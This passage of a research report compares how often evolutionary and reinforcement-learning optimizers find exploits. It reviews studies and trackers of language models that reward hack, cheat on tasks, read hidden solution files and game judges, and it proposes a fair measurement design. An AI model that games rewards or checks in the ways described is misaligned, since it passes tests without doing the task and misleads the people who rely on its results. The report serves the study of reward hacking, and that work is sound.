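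A single detection probability for each family, averaged over all periods, would be misleading. Suppose researchers noticed 20 percent of exploits in an early period and 80 percent in a later one, whichever optimizer they used. Suppose also that the evolutionary and policy-gradient families each have 10,000 runs and a true exploit rate of 2 percent, but 9,000 of the evolutionary runs are early and 9,000 of the policy-gradient runs are late. Researchers would then notice 52 evolutionary exploits and 148 policy-gradient ones. Correcting both totals with the same average detection probability of 50 percent would give exploit rates of about 1 and 3 percent, although the true rates are equal. Researchers would have to correct each period separately, using the detection probability of the detection methods in use at the time.

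## What side-by-side comparisons of optimizers have found

Few studies have run evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on the same flawed objective and counted the exploits each one found. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* did this with its SocioHack benchmark of 72 simulated rule systems, giving every method the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning rediscovered the most loopholes in rules based on real regulations, but not the most in invented rules.

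### Sixty attempts per rule system

The 32 environments in SocioHack's Historical set come from real rules on subjects such as airline tickets, drug patents and the salary cap in American basketball. People had exploited loopholes in these rules, and later amendments closed them. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. The key for airline tickets has ten entries, including one against "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveler buys a cheap connecting flight and gets off at the connection.

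A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan for earning a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences from instructions that the first model isn't given, and computes the score. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, so later plans can't use it.

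The researchers compared four methods, each with 60 attempts per environment:

- Reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO. It sampled six plans in each of ten rounds and updated the model's weights after every round.
- The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, started with a population of plans that the model had written. It picked two parents, favoring high scores, had the model combine them and alter the result, and then kept the best plans.
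- Best-of-N sampling generated all 60 plans at once, with no feedback.
- Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of closed loopholes but never changed its weights.

The table shows each method's recall, the percentage of amendments in the answer key whose loophole at least one of the method's plans exploited. The first column counts only the first strategy each method found.

| Method | Historical, first strategy | Historical, all | Synthetic, all | Fictional, all |
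|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Evolutionary search | 43.44 | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 33.75 | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 31.87 | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

The Historical percentages are consistent with a total of 320 amendments, or ten per environment. If that is the total, reinforcement learning found about 196 of the loopholes and evolutionary search about 171, a difference of less than one per environment. After the first strategy, the two methods were three loopholes apart. One strategy can cover many loopholes because it may combine several tricks. For example, a single airline strategy from reinforcement learning matched nine of the ten amendments.

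The table has no error bars, but another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of the noise. The researchers reran reinforcement learning on three Historical environments with five different strengths of KL penalty, which seemed to make little difference. If one treats those runs as repeats, recall in a single environment had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. For two methods with that much noise, the difference between their averages over 32 environments would have a standard error of

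$$8.6 \times \sqrt{2/32} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

The 7.8-point lead is more than three times as large, so luck in individual runs probably doesn't explain it. A different choice of regulations could still have changed the lead.

The other two sets contain 20 environments each. The Synthetic ones have loopholes that the researchers planted, and the Fictional ones move the same loopholes to invented worlds such as magical academies. Reinforcement learning and evolution tied on the Synthetic set, and evolution led by 7.4 points on the Fictional set. Averaged over all 72 environments, recall was 56.1 percent for reinforcement learning, 54.8 percent for evolution and 53.0 percent for best-of-N sampling.

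The researchers point out that a planted environment has its weakness in one place, whereas a real regulation has several, which favors a method that keeps adapting after each one closes. This explains why reinforcement learning would lose its advantage in a planted environment, but not why it would fall 8.5 points behind best-of-N sampling on the Fictional set. One possible reason is that policy gradients tend to concentrate on a few well-rewarded answers, so sixty independent plans from the original model may have been more varied.

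### The judge that matched plans to amendments

Gemini-3-flash also decided which strategies counted, by reading an amendment and a list of strategies and judging whether each one exploited the weakness that the amendment was meant to fix. To check these decisions, the researchers took 100 pairs of strategies and amendments from the Historical set, half of which Gemini had called matches. Two people labeled every pair without seeing Gemini's answer, and a third settled their disagreements.

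Gemini agreed with the final label on 93 pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.93 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.86,$$

which is high. The two people had agreed with each other on only 83 percent of the pairs, though, so it is often debatable whether a plan exploits a given loophole.

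In three of its seven errors, Gemini credited a plan that only did what the amendment required. The researchers also warn that Gemini may score broad strategies too leniently. Such leniency would probably have helped evolution, whose Historical strategies were less specific (2.15 on a four-point scale, against 2.59 for reinforcement learning). Lenient scoring is therefore unlikely to explain reinforcement learning's lead on real regulations.

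A bigger worry is that the same model, Gemini, scored the plans during training and matched them to the amendments afterward. A method could improve on both measures by learning to exploit Gemini's biases. Human annotators accepted 89.8 percent of a sample of Gemini's translations from plans into actions. The researchers also found that Qwen couldn't reliably predict which of two plans Gemini would score higher, and they take this as evidence that the plans target the rules rather than Gemini's biases. The Qwen result is only partly reassuring, because training can reinforce whatever Gemini rewards even if Qwen can't predict it.

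### Evolving text with a frozen model

The most serious limit on the comparison is that reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, while evolution changed only the written plans. Evolution could have trailed on the Historical set because selection is a weaker way to optimize, or because a model with frozen weights keeps writing similar plans whichever ones are selected. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by training the weights with both evolution strategies and GRPO, but it used only one simple task.

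Among the methods that kept the weights frozen, evolution beat iterative prompting on all three sets, by 6 to 11 points, so breeding good plans found more loopholes than repeatedly asking for new ones. Best-of-N sampling, which doesn't breed plans, was slightly ahead of evolution on the Historical and Fictional sets and 8 points behind on the Synthetic set.

Even the near-tie between the two methods' first strategies is hard to interpret. Iterative prompting and reinforcement learning start with the same model, and reinforcement learning changes it very little in the first few rounds. Yet the first strategies from reinforcement learning covered 44.37 percent of the amendments, compared with 31.87 percent for iterative prompting. Unless most of the first successes came late in training, something besides the weight updates must have differed between the two methods.

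Recall may also miss some of evolution's exploits. On the four-point scales, evolution's Historical strategies scored 2.95 for severity and 1.91 for feasibility, compared with 1.93 and 2.80 for reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to invented details about institutions. Evolution kept the plans that scored best, so these implausible plans must have done well in the simulator. A plan that earns points because the simulator accepts a made-up procedure exploits the simulator, even though it matches no amendment. Counting such plans as exploits might put evolution ahead.

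The KL penalty also didn't work as it had for Qiu and colleagues, who found that a small one was enough to stop GRPO from producing nonsense. In the three SocioHack environments, average recall was 70 percent without a penalty and between 67 and 73 percent with one. The reason may be that an optimizer could exploit the historical loopholes without moving far from the original model's behavior, since best-of-N sampling from that model found over half of them with no training.

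### Selection, prompts and weights

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) compared selection with gradient training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an earlier study that did not include an evolutionary algorithm. They used best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning to optimize against a learned reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The reward model's score usually keeps rising while an independent measure of quality first improves and then gets worse. Best-of-N sampling resembles a single generation of evolution with no mutation, so selection alone can be enough to exploit a flawed score.

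Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of improving a language model against an imperfect score: training its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. Selection has a known limit. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_n$ is the distribution of the best of $n$ answers, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

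For 60 answers, the limit is about 3.1 nats. Selection also can't return an answer that the model never sampled. If an exploit appears in 5 percent of the original model's answers, a batch of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing it. That chance falls to 0.6 percent for an exploit that appears in 1 answer in 10,000. Training the weights can make a rare exploit common if early samples happen to include it.

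Wahi argues that methods with greater reach don't always exploit more, because the outcome also depends on where the score is wrong. A method may move far from the original model into a region where the score is accurate, and a small change may be enough to concentrate on an exploit that was already common. If the score is too high by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks answers correctly, so no optimizer gains from the error.

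Wahi also cites a production system in which an automated change to a prompt, with no change to the weights, raised a judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi's comparison is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models, so it can explain how a ranking might reverse but not how often that happens.

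Evolutionary methods differ in what they change. Evolution strategies and the genetic algorithms that train game-playing networks change weights, as GRPO does, while EvoPrompt changes text and AlphaEvolve changes programs. If an exploit is easy to reach by editing text but requires a very unusual set of weights, EvoPrompt might find it when neither GRPO nor evolution strategies would.

### Hunting for bugs in video games

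Automated game testing could provide a fairer comparison, since testers can count the bugs that each method finds in the same game. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) first analyzed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games, then used the results to design automatic checks for crashes, games that get stuck, errors in the game's logic and unfair game balance.

Their system, Wuji, combines the two families of optimizer. It starts with a population of randomly initialized neural networks that play the game. An evolutionary algorithm with several objectives diversifies the situations the population explores, and reinforcement learning makes the networks better at completing the game's missions. Both matter because a bug may appear only after a difficult task, which a poor player never completes, or in a place a good player has no reason to visit.

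Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, and the developers confirmed them. This is good evidence that combining evolutionary algorithms with reinforcement learning works, but the bugs can't be credited to either method alone. They also aren't necessarily exploits. A crash normally gives a player no advantage, and a tester that finds one has done what its designers wanted. Bug counts are therefore better evidence of how widely a method searches than of whether it would keep using a bug to raise its score.

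Later work has not supplied the missing comparison. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) reused Wuji but switched off the evolutionary half to see how different reinforcement learning algorithms affected bug detection. Running the evolutionary half alone as well would have given the comparison needed here. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (October 2026) still described Wuji as one of the most recent systems to combine bug detection with automated exploration.

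### Five reinforcement learning algorithms

Exploit rates also seem to vary among reinforcement learning algorithms. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compared five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. PPO and A3C are policy-gradient methods, DQN and Rainbow are value-based, and SAC trains a policy with the help of learned values.

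Three experts labeled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them. A3C had the highest rate, at 26.4 percent, and SAC the lowest, at 17.8 percent. Shihab and colleagues attribute the difference to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's more cautious updates. If the labeled episodes were independent and split evenly among the algorithms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 14 points. Episodes from the same training run tend to resemble each other, so the real interval is probably wider.

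Hacking rates differed more between environments than between algorithms. The experts found hacking in 28.7 percent of Atari episodes and 16.2 percent of episodes with simulated robots. In their standard forms, SAC is for continuous actions such as joint forces, while DQN and Rainbow are for discrete ones such as joystick moves, so the algorithms may have run on different mixes of environments. If they did, some of the gap between algorithms would be due to the environments. But if all algorithms were equally prone to hacking within each of these two kinds of environment, Atari's share of episodes would have to be 69 percentage points higher for A3C than for SAC to produce the whole 8.6-point gap.

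Reward design also affected hacking. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, Shihab and colleagues varied how closely the reward matched the true objective, how often the agent received it and how complicated it was. A close match lowered hacking by 31.2 percent, and frequent rewards lowered it by 18.7 percent. If these figures are percentage points, as they appear to be, both effects were at least twice as large as the gap between A3C and SAC.

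Some of the labeled behavior would not count as an exploit in this report. "Objective misalignment" made up 18.7 percent of the cases, and one of its examples is an agent that takes an inefficient route. The team also ran automatic detectors on all 15,247 episodes and got an overall rate of 23.7 percent, but it acknowledges that this analysis is circular because the detectors supplied the labels. All these figures come from the paper's first version, from July 2025. The January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, also covers language models.

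### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

The spread is much wider among commercial language models. In 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
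| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, although as far as outsiders know, all five models were produced by gradient-based training. Gray Swan's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model has done the task. The companies use different data, checks and safety training, and any of these could contribute to the difference.

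These rates measure how often a finished model cheats, not how often a training run produces a model that cheats, so they are not exploit rates. One run that produced a model that cheats constantly would give a higher rate than a hundred runs whose models each cheat once. The rates do show how much behavior can vary when the broad type of optimizer stays the same.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a similar benchmark, CheatBench, in 2026. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on it, more than twice its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest rate at 39 percent, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75 percent and Grok 78 percent. Claude cheated much less than Grok or Gemini in both tests, though the rates for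 all three differed between the tests.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a much narrower range in its cybersecurity tests. It ran each model 475 times, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1 percent for Claude 4.7 Opus and between 11.4 and 14.1 percent for three GPT-5 models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI concluded that how much a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including alignment training, and not only on its capability.

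The starting model matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to teach language models exploits on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks. When the team trained models on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended the hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. SocioHack's main comparison and Qiu and colleagues' conciseness experiment both used Qwen models, so their results may not apply to other model families.

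### What the word "evolutionary" predicts

SocioHack also varied other parts of the reinforcement learning setup, and its results show that the type of optimizer may explain little. The table compares the effects on recall. The first two rows use all 32 Historical environments, and the last two use only three of them.

| What changed | Recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search or reinforcement learning | 53% or 61% | 8 points |
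| The model trained with reinforcement learning (five models) | 46% to 61% | 15 points |
| Randomness in the plans (temperature 0.3 to 1.5) | 57% to 80% | 23 points |
| Strength of the KL penalty | 67% to 73% | 7 points |

Replacing the model had almost twice the effect of replacing the optimizer. All four other models scored lower with reinforcement learning than the main model did with evolution. Since the researchers tried evolution on only one model, nobody knows whether it would have scored lower than reinforcement learning on the other four. The temperature result is less certain, because the three environments contain only about 30 amendments in total, so a 23-point difference is about seven amendments.

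The training environments also mattered. On Fictional rules, the best version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on Historical rules scored more than 15 points higher than the one trained on Fictional rules. That would put reinforcement learning ahead of evolution on the Fictional set, where it had trailed by 7 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of Historical training, because the researchers picked the best of several saved versions.

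Ranges like these don't prove that the optimizer has no effect. A small effect can be real, and the widest range in a table partly reflects how many settings the researchers tried. But if the type of optimizer explained exploits well, the difference between evolutionary and other methods should usually go in the same direction, and it has not. Despite their worse reputation, evolutionary methods exploited less than reinforcement learning on SocioHack's real regulations and in the conciseness experiment, where GRPO sometimes hacked and evolution strategies did not. They exploited more on SocioHack's fictional regulations.

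The word "evolutionary" also refers to different methods in these studies. EvoPrompt uses a language model to recombine written plans, whereas evolution strategies average small random changes to a network's weights. Both rely on scoring many variants, but so does best-of-N sampling, and GRPO scores a group of answers before each update. More specific properties, such as elitism, averaging and the starting point, have clearer effects. If the algorithm starts with a language model that has already learned the loophole, it may not need to search for it.

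## How to measure exploit rates fairly across optimizers

A fair comparison would train the same network with each optimizer many times, in the same environments and with the same amount of play, and would count runs without exploits as carefully as runs with them. SocioHack met some of these conditions, but its reinforcement learning changed a model's weights while its evolutionary search changed only text. A full study would be expensive, mainly because runs in the same environment tend to turn out alike, so it would need many environments.

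### Equal play or equal score

Some optimizers improve faster than others, so "exploit rate" could mean two different things. One is the rate at an equal evaluation budget,

$$r(B) = \Pr(\text{the policy uses an exploit after } B \text{ evaluations}),$$

and the other is the rate at an equal proxy score,

$$q(s) = \Pr(\text{the policy uses an exploit when its score first reaches } s).$$

Comparing optimizers after the same number of episodes can rank them in the opposite order from comparing them at the same score. Suppose that after a million episodes, a genetic algorithm averages 900 points and uses an exploit in 10 percent of runs, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) averages 1,500 points and uses one in 20 percent. If only 5 percent of the PPO runs were using an exploit when they first reached 900 points, then PPO exploits less often at that score, and its rate is higher after a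 million episodes because it reached higher scores.

A team with a budget of a million episodes needs $r(B)$ to choose an optimizer. The quantity $q(s)$ is for judging which of two trained policies with the same score is more likely to exploit a bug.

The measure of optimization used can change how two optimizers compare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimized against the proxies using best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO. At the same KL divergence from the original model, best-of-$n$ had both improved more and over-optimized more than PPO. At the same proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized.

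Researchers face a similar choice when benchmarking numerical optimizers. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer to fix a target and count the evaluations each algorithm needs to reach it, because "seven times faster" has a clear meaning and "a score half as large" usually doesn't. That objection to fixed budgets matters less for exploit rates, since a 20 percent chance of an exploit means the same thing at any budget. Their reason for counting evaluations instead of processor time still applies, because processor time depends on the machine and the programming language. For policies, counting simulated time steps is better still, since a robot that falls over after one second uses much less simulation than one that walks for a minute.

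The target scores should be ones that a run can reach without an exploit. In Q\*bert, perhaps only an exploit can score a million points within the time limit, in which case every run that reached that target would have used one, whichever optimizer produced it. The study should also report how many of each optimizer's runs never reach the targets, because an optimizer that rarely gets to 900 points could have a low $q(900)$ based on only a few runs.

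### Seven optimizers

Comparing one evolutionary algorithm with one policy-gradient algorithm would leave several explanations open for any difference in exploit rates, because the two would differ in many ways. A comparison across a chain of algorithms, each differing as little as possible from the next, is more informative.

| Optimizer | Compare with | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | All the others | Random search doesn't learn from the scores |
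| Genetic algorithm | Canonical ES | The genetic algorithm keeps its best individual intact; canonical ES averages |
| Canonical ES | Gradient-estimating ES | Canonical ES discards the weaker variants; gradient-estimating ES uses them all |
| Gradient-estimating ES | REINFORCE | ES puts its noise in the parameters; REINFORCE puts it in the actions |
| Policy gradient with parameter noise | REINFORCE | Both use the same update, but only one adds noise to the parameters |
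| PPO | REINFORCE | PPO limits the size of each update and usually discounts later rewards |

Random search samples parameter vectors around the starting point and keeps the best one. If it finds an exploit as often as the genetic algorithm does, the exploit was easy to find by chance, and selection doesn't explain why the genetic algorithm found it.

PPO differs from REINFORCE in more than one way, so the study should also run a version of PPO without discounting. It should also run ES both with and without sampled actions, since GRPO may have hacked in the conciseness experiment only because it sampled its answers.

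Every optimizer should train the same network from the same initial parameters. This puts the genetic algorithm at a slight disadvantage, because it normally starts from a varied random population and would now start from small variations on one network. A few extra runs with its usual random population would show how much that matters. The robots' bodies should also stay fixed, since letting an optimizer change them is a separate cause of exploits.

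### Equal tuning

Each optimizer has settings, such as the learning rate or the amount of noise, and a team that spends a month tuning its favorite will make it look better than it is. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) found that the optimizer most likely to come out best depends on how many combinations of settings the researchers can try. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) therefore compared optimizers at four fixed tuning budgets, of which the smallest was a single run and the others used random search over the settings. It also points out that researchers choose which settings to tune. Adam, a popular gradient method, is easy to tune if they adjust only its learning rate and much harder if they adjust all four of its settings. A fair comparison gives each optimizer the same number of trials, however many settings it has.

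Tuning affects exploit rates even more than it affects scores. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny language model to multiply single digits, using a checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer to every question. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 3 percentage points on average over ten runs at a learning rate of 0.001, and by 60 points at 0.003. The checker's scores were almost identical at both settings, so a team that saw only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either one. Luck also mattered, as the final share at the lower learning rate ranged from 2 to 56 percent.

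If a study uses one "best" setting for each optimizer, its ranking of them could be an accident of tuning. Dividing each optimizer's runs among all the settings that score within a small margin of its best would be safer.

Tuning can also select for exploits, because the settings with the highest scores may be the ones that led the optimizer to an exploit. Tuning in a patched copy of each environment avoids this, since high scores there must come from the intended behavior. Real teams don't have patched copies, so the study could repeat part of the comparison with settings tuned in the flawed environments. The difference would show how much ordinary tuning adds to the exploit rate.

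### Planted exploits and old bugs

Researchers can measure exploits most reliably when they plant the flaw themselves, because the program can then record every use of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games for language models. They either hid the solution in a small file system they gave the models or put a bug in the game's code. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let a player put a large disk on a smaller one. The software flagged a hack whenever a model read the solution or used the bug.

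Access to the solution file has six levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the instructions give the file's location. At the hardest, the file is encrypted and the key is in a different folder. Each trial was a series of three games. On average, twelve models used the planted bugs in 35 percent of trials and read the hidden solutions in 13 percent. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so these aren't exploit rates for training runs, but the method would work during training too. They acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, so the automatic flag should count as an exploit only if the score also goes up.

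For a comparison of optimizers, the planted flaws should vary in the features that supposedly favor one method over another:

- **A long streak.** The bug needs 20 identical actions in a row and pays nothing before that, which should favor parameter noise.
- **One odd action.** The bug needs a single unlikely move, which should suit optimizers that sample every action.
- **A late payoff.** The reward comes a thousand steps after the trigger, which should put discounted PPO at a disadvantage.
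- **A narrow target.** The bug pays enormously but works only for very precise parameters, so a genetic algorithm should keep it and ES should average it away.

Each of these can come in easier and harder versions, such as streaks of 5, 10 and 20. If parameter noise helps with long streaks, the advantage of ES over REINFORCE should grow with streak length. That pattern would be more convincing evidence than a single difference in overall rates.

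The other half of the environments should have natural bugs, each in an original and a patched version. Old simulators such as those of Karl Sims and Nick Cheney's team would be good candidates if their code still runs. Modern reinforcement learning environments can supply many more. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the training of one system, for problems the team found partly by auditing what its agents did. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks and were unrelated to exploits. In one coding environment, SWE-Gym, the project's version history revealed the correct fix. A study needs bugs from both sources, because those from reinforcement learning are biased toward what it can find, and the famous simulator bugs are biased toward what evolution can find.

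The patched versions make good controls. If a policy's score collapses in the patched environment, the policy probably depended on the bug. Patches can also block exploits without spoiling the task. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple repairs removed 88 percent of the exploits, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

### Are planted exploits like natural ones?

Planted exploits may not resemble the ones that occur by accident, and research on software testing suggests this is a serious problem. Fuzzers are programs that look for bugs by feeding other programs huge numbers of altered inputs. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of 733,000 processor-hours, mostly on programs with artificial bugs from a bug-finding competition. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 artificial bugs in those programs but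 none of the 50 known natural bugs.

Bundt and colleagues attribute this partly to location. The artificial bugs were close to the code a program runs most often, whereas the natural ones were in code that few inputs reach. They recommend planting bugs farther from the common paths and giving them more complicated triggers. In a simulator, this would mean planting flaws in situations a competent policy rarely encounters, such as a robot lying on its back.

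Harder bugs wouldn't fully answer the objection, though, because the ranking of the optimizers could also change. In SocioHack, reinforcement learning led on real regulations but not on planted loopholes.

It would help to plant copies of historical bugs, such as Euler's method or an overflowing counter, in a new simulator that is otherwise sound. The study could then check whether optimizers rank the same way on planted and natural flaws, but this takes many runs. If half the environments have planted flaws and half have natural ones, each half estimates the gap between two optimizers' exploit rates with twice the variance of the full study. The difference between the two estimates has four times the full study's variance, so detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point gap.

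Any claim about how often exploits happen in ordinary research has to be based on natural bugs, because the person who plants a flaw decides how common it is and how easy it is to exploit. Planted flaws are useful for finding out *why* one optimizer exploits more than another.

### What to record

Researchers should record every run, including failed and restarted ones. For each run, they should note whether any candidate found an exploit during training, when this first happened, and whether the final policy still used it.

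Thirty test games of the final policy are too few to detect rare exploits. A policy that cheats in 5 percent of its games has a 21 percent chance of playing 30 games without cheating. With 100 games, the chance falls to 0.6 percent.

The time to the first exploit is missing for every run that never finds one. Leaving these runs out would make exploits seem quicker to find than they are. Hansen and colleagues handle the same problem by imagining that the researcher restarts the optimizer until a run succeeds. If a share $p$ of runs finds an exploit, the average number of evaluations is then

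$$\bar T = \bar T_{\text{found}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar T_{\text{none}},$$

where $\bar T_{\text{found}}$ is the average time to the exploit in runs that found one and $\bar T_{\text{none}}$ is the average length of the others. Suppose two of ten runs find an exploit, after 300,000 and 500,000 evaluations, and the other eight stop at a million. The average is 400,000 plus four times a million, or 4.4 million evaluations. The result depends on when the unsuccessful runs stop, so every optimizer needs the same stopping rule.

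### Judging behavior without knowing the optimizer

For natural bugs, people will still have to judge some of the behavior, and they may see what they expect. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* lists conditions that make observations prone to bias, including unclear definitions, subjective judgments and observers with an interest in the result. All three apply when a researcher decides whether a strange gait is an exploit.

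The usual remedy is blinding, in which raters don't know which group a subject belongs to. How much it helps is uncertain. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites an analysis of animal studies of multiple sclerosis in which the average effect was about 40 percent larger when assessors weren't blinded. But *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*, which covers 7,140 comparisons, found no overall difference between blinded and unblinded studies, though it did find a small one for behavioral outcomes, which are the closest to what raters would judge here. Blinding also takes very little effort when raters work from recordings.

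Raters would watch clips from all seven optimizers in random order, mixed with clips from the patched environments. Before they start, they need a written statement of what each environment is for, since that can decide whether a behavior is an exploit. Hiding the labels may not be enough to blind the raters, since policies that sample their actions tend to move jerkily, which could reveal the optimizer. The researchers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the optimizer and checking whether they do better than chance.

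Two people should rate each clip, with a third to settle disagreements. Even then, some cases will be debatable, as they were in SocioHack.

Automatic checks can catch what raters miss. In a physics simulator, the most useful one compares a body's energy with the work that its motors have done. The software raises a flag if

$$E(t) - E(0) > W(t) + \delta ,$$

where $E$ is the body's total energy, $W(t)$ is the work done by the motors up to time $t$, and $\delta$ allows for ordinary rounding errors. This would have caught Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots. It would not catch a tall creature that falls over to gain speed, because falling turns stored energy into motion without creating any.

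Another check is to replay the behavior with a shorter time step. In the earlier example of Euler's method, halving the step would cut the fast-swinging part's energy gain in one second from 50-fold to about 7-fold. A gait that depends on such errors would become much slower, while one that doesn't would hardly change.

### How many runs

Suppose that one optimizer's true exploit rate is 10 percent and another's is 20 percent. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level), and want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of independent runs they need for each optimizer is

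$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.15. The number $z_\alpha = 1.96$ comes from the significance level. It is how many standard errors apart the measured rates must be before the researchers announce a difference. The number $z_\beta = 0.84$ comes from the power, and adds enough margin for a real difference to clear that bar 80 percent of the time. The formula gives

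$$n = \frac{(0.990 + 0.421)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 199 .$$

A slightly simpler version, in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives 197.

These 199 runs have to be independent, but runs in the same environment aren't. If one run finds a hole in a wall, the next probably will too. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between environments. It is zero if every environment has the same exploit rate, and one if exploits occur in either all or none of each environment's runs. With an average rate of 15 percent, $\rho$ would be 0.3 if 37 percent of the environments had an exploit rate of about 40 percent and the rest had a rate of zero.

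With $m$ runs in each environment, the required number of runs grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

for ten runs per environment. Each run partly repeats what the nine others in its environment have already shown, so it adds less information than an independent run would. Multiplying 199 by 3.7 gives about 740 runs for each optimizer.

| Runs per environment | Design effect | Runs per optimizer | Environments |
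|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 199 | 199 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 438 | 88 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 737 | 74 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1,334 | 67 |

Going from 10 to 20 runs per environment nearly doubles the total computation but reduces the number of environments needed by only seven. A study with a dozen environments could not reach the target no matter how many times it ran each one.

A correlation of 0.3 is high by the standards of other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.2. At 0.1, the study would need only about 380 runs per optimizer. But simulators may well differ more than classrooms do, since a bug is either there or not. A small pilot study would give a better estimate of the correlation than a guess.

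The factor of 3.7 also assumes that each optimizer has its own set of environments. If the optimizers share environments, researchers can compare them within each one, so an environment that is easy to exploit raises both rates without changing the difference between them. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show for medical trials that the factor then falls to $1-\rho$. Here that would be 0.7, or about 140 runs.

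However, this holds only if the gap between the two optimizers is the same in every environment, and the planted bugs are meant to make it vary. If the two optimizers' rates across environments had a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 45 environments and 450 runs per optimizer. If the rates were unrelated, sharing environments would save nothing. *Update on the General Practice Optimising Structured Monitoring to Improve Clinical Outcomes* describes a diabetes trial that was planned without the possible saving because the correlation was hard to estimate. Planning for 740 is cautious in the same way.

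Other complications increase the number of runs needed. Seven optimizers make 21 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5 percent level would probably produce some false alarms. Dividing the 5 percent among all 21 tests limits false alarms but raises the basic requirement from 199 runs to about 380, so it is better to choose one or two main comparisons in advance. Rating errors also raise the basic requirement, to about 317 runs if raters catch 90 percent of exploits and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs, because true rates of 10 and 20 percent then look like 13.5 and 22 percent. Rare exploits require even more runs, because distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 independent runs per optimizer.

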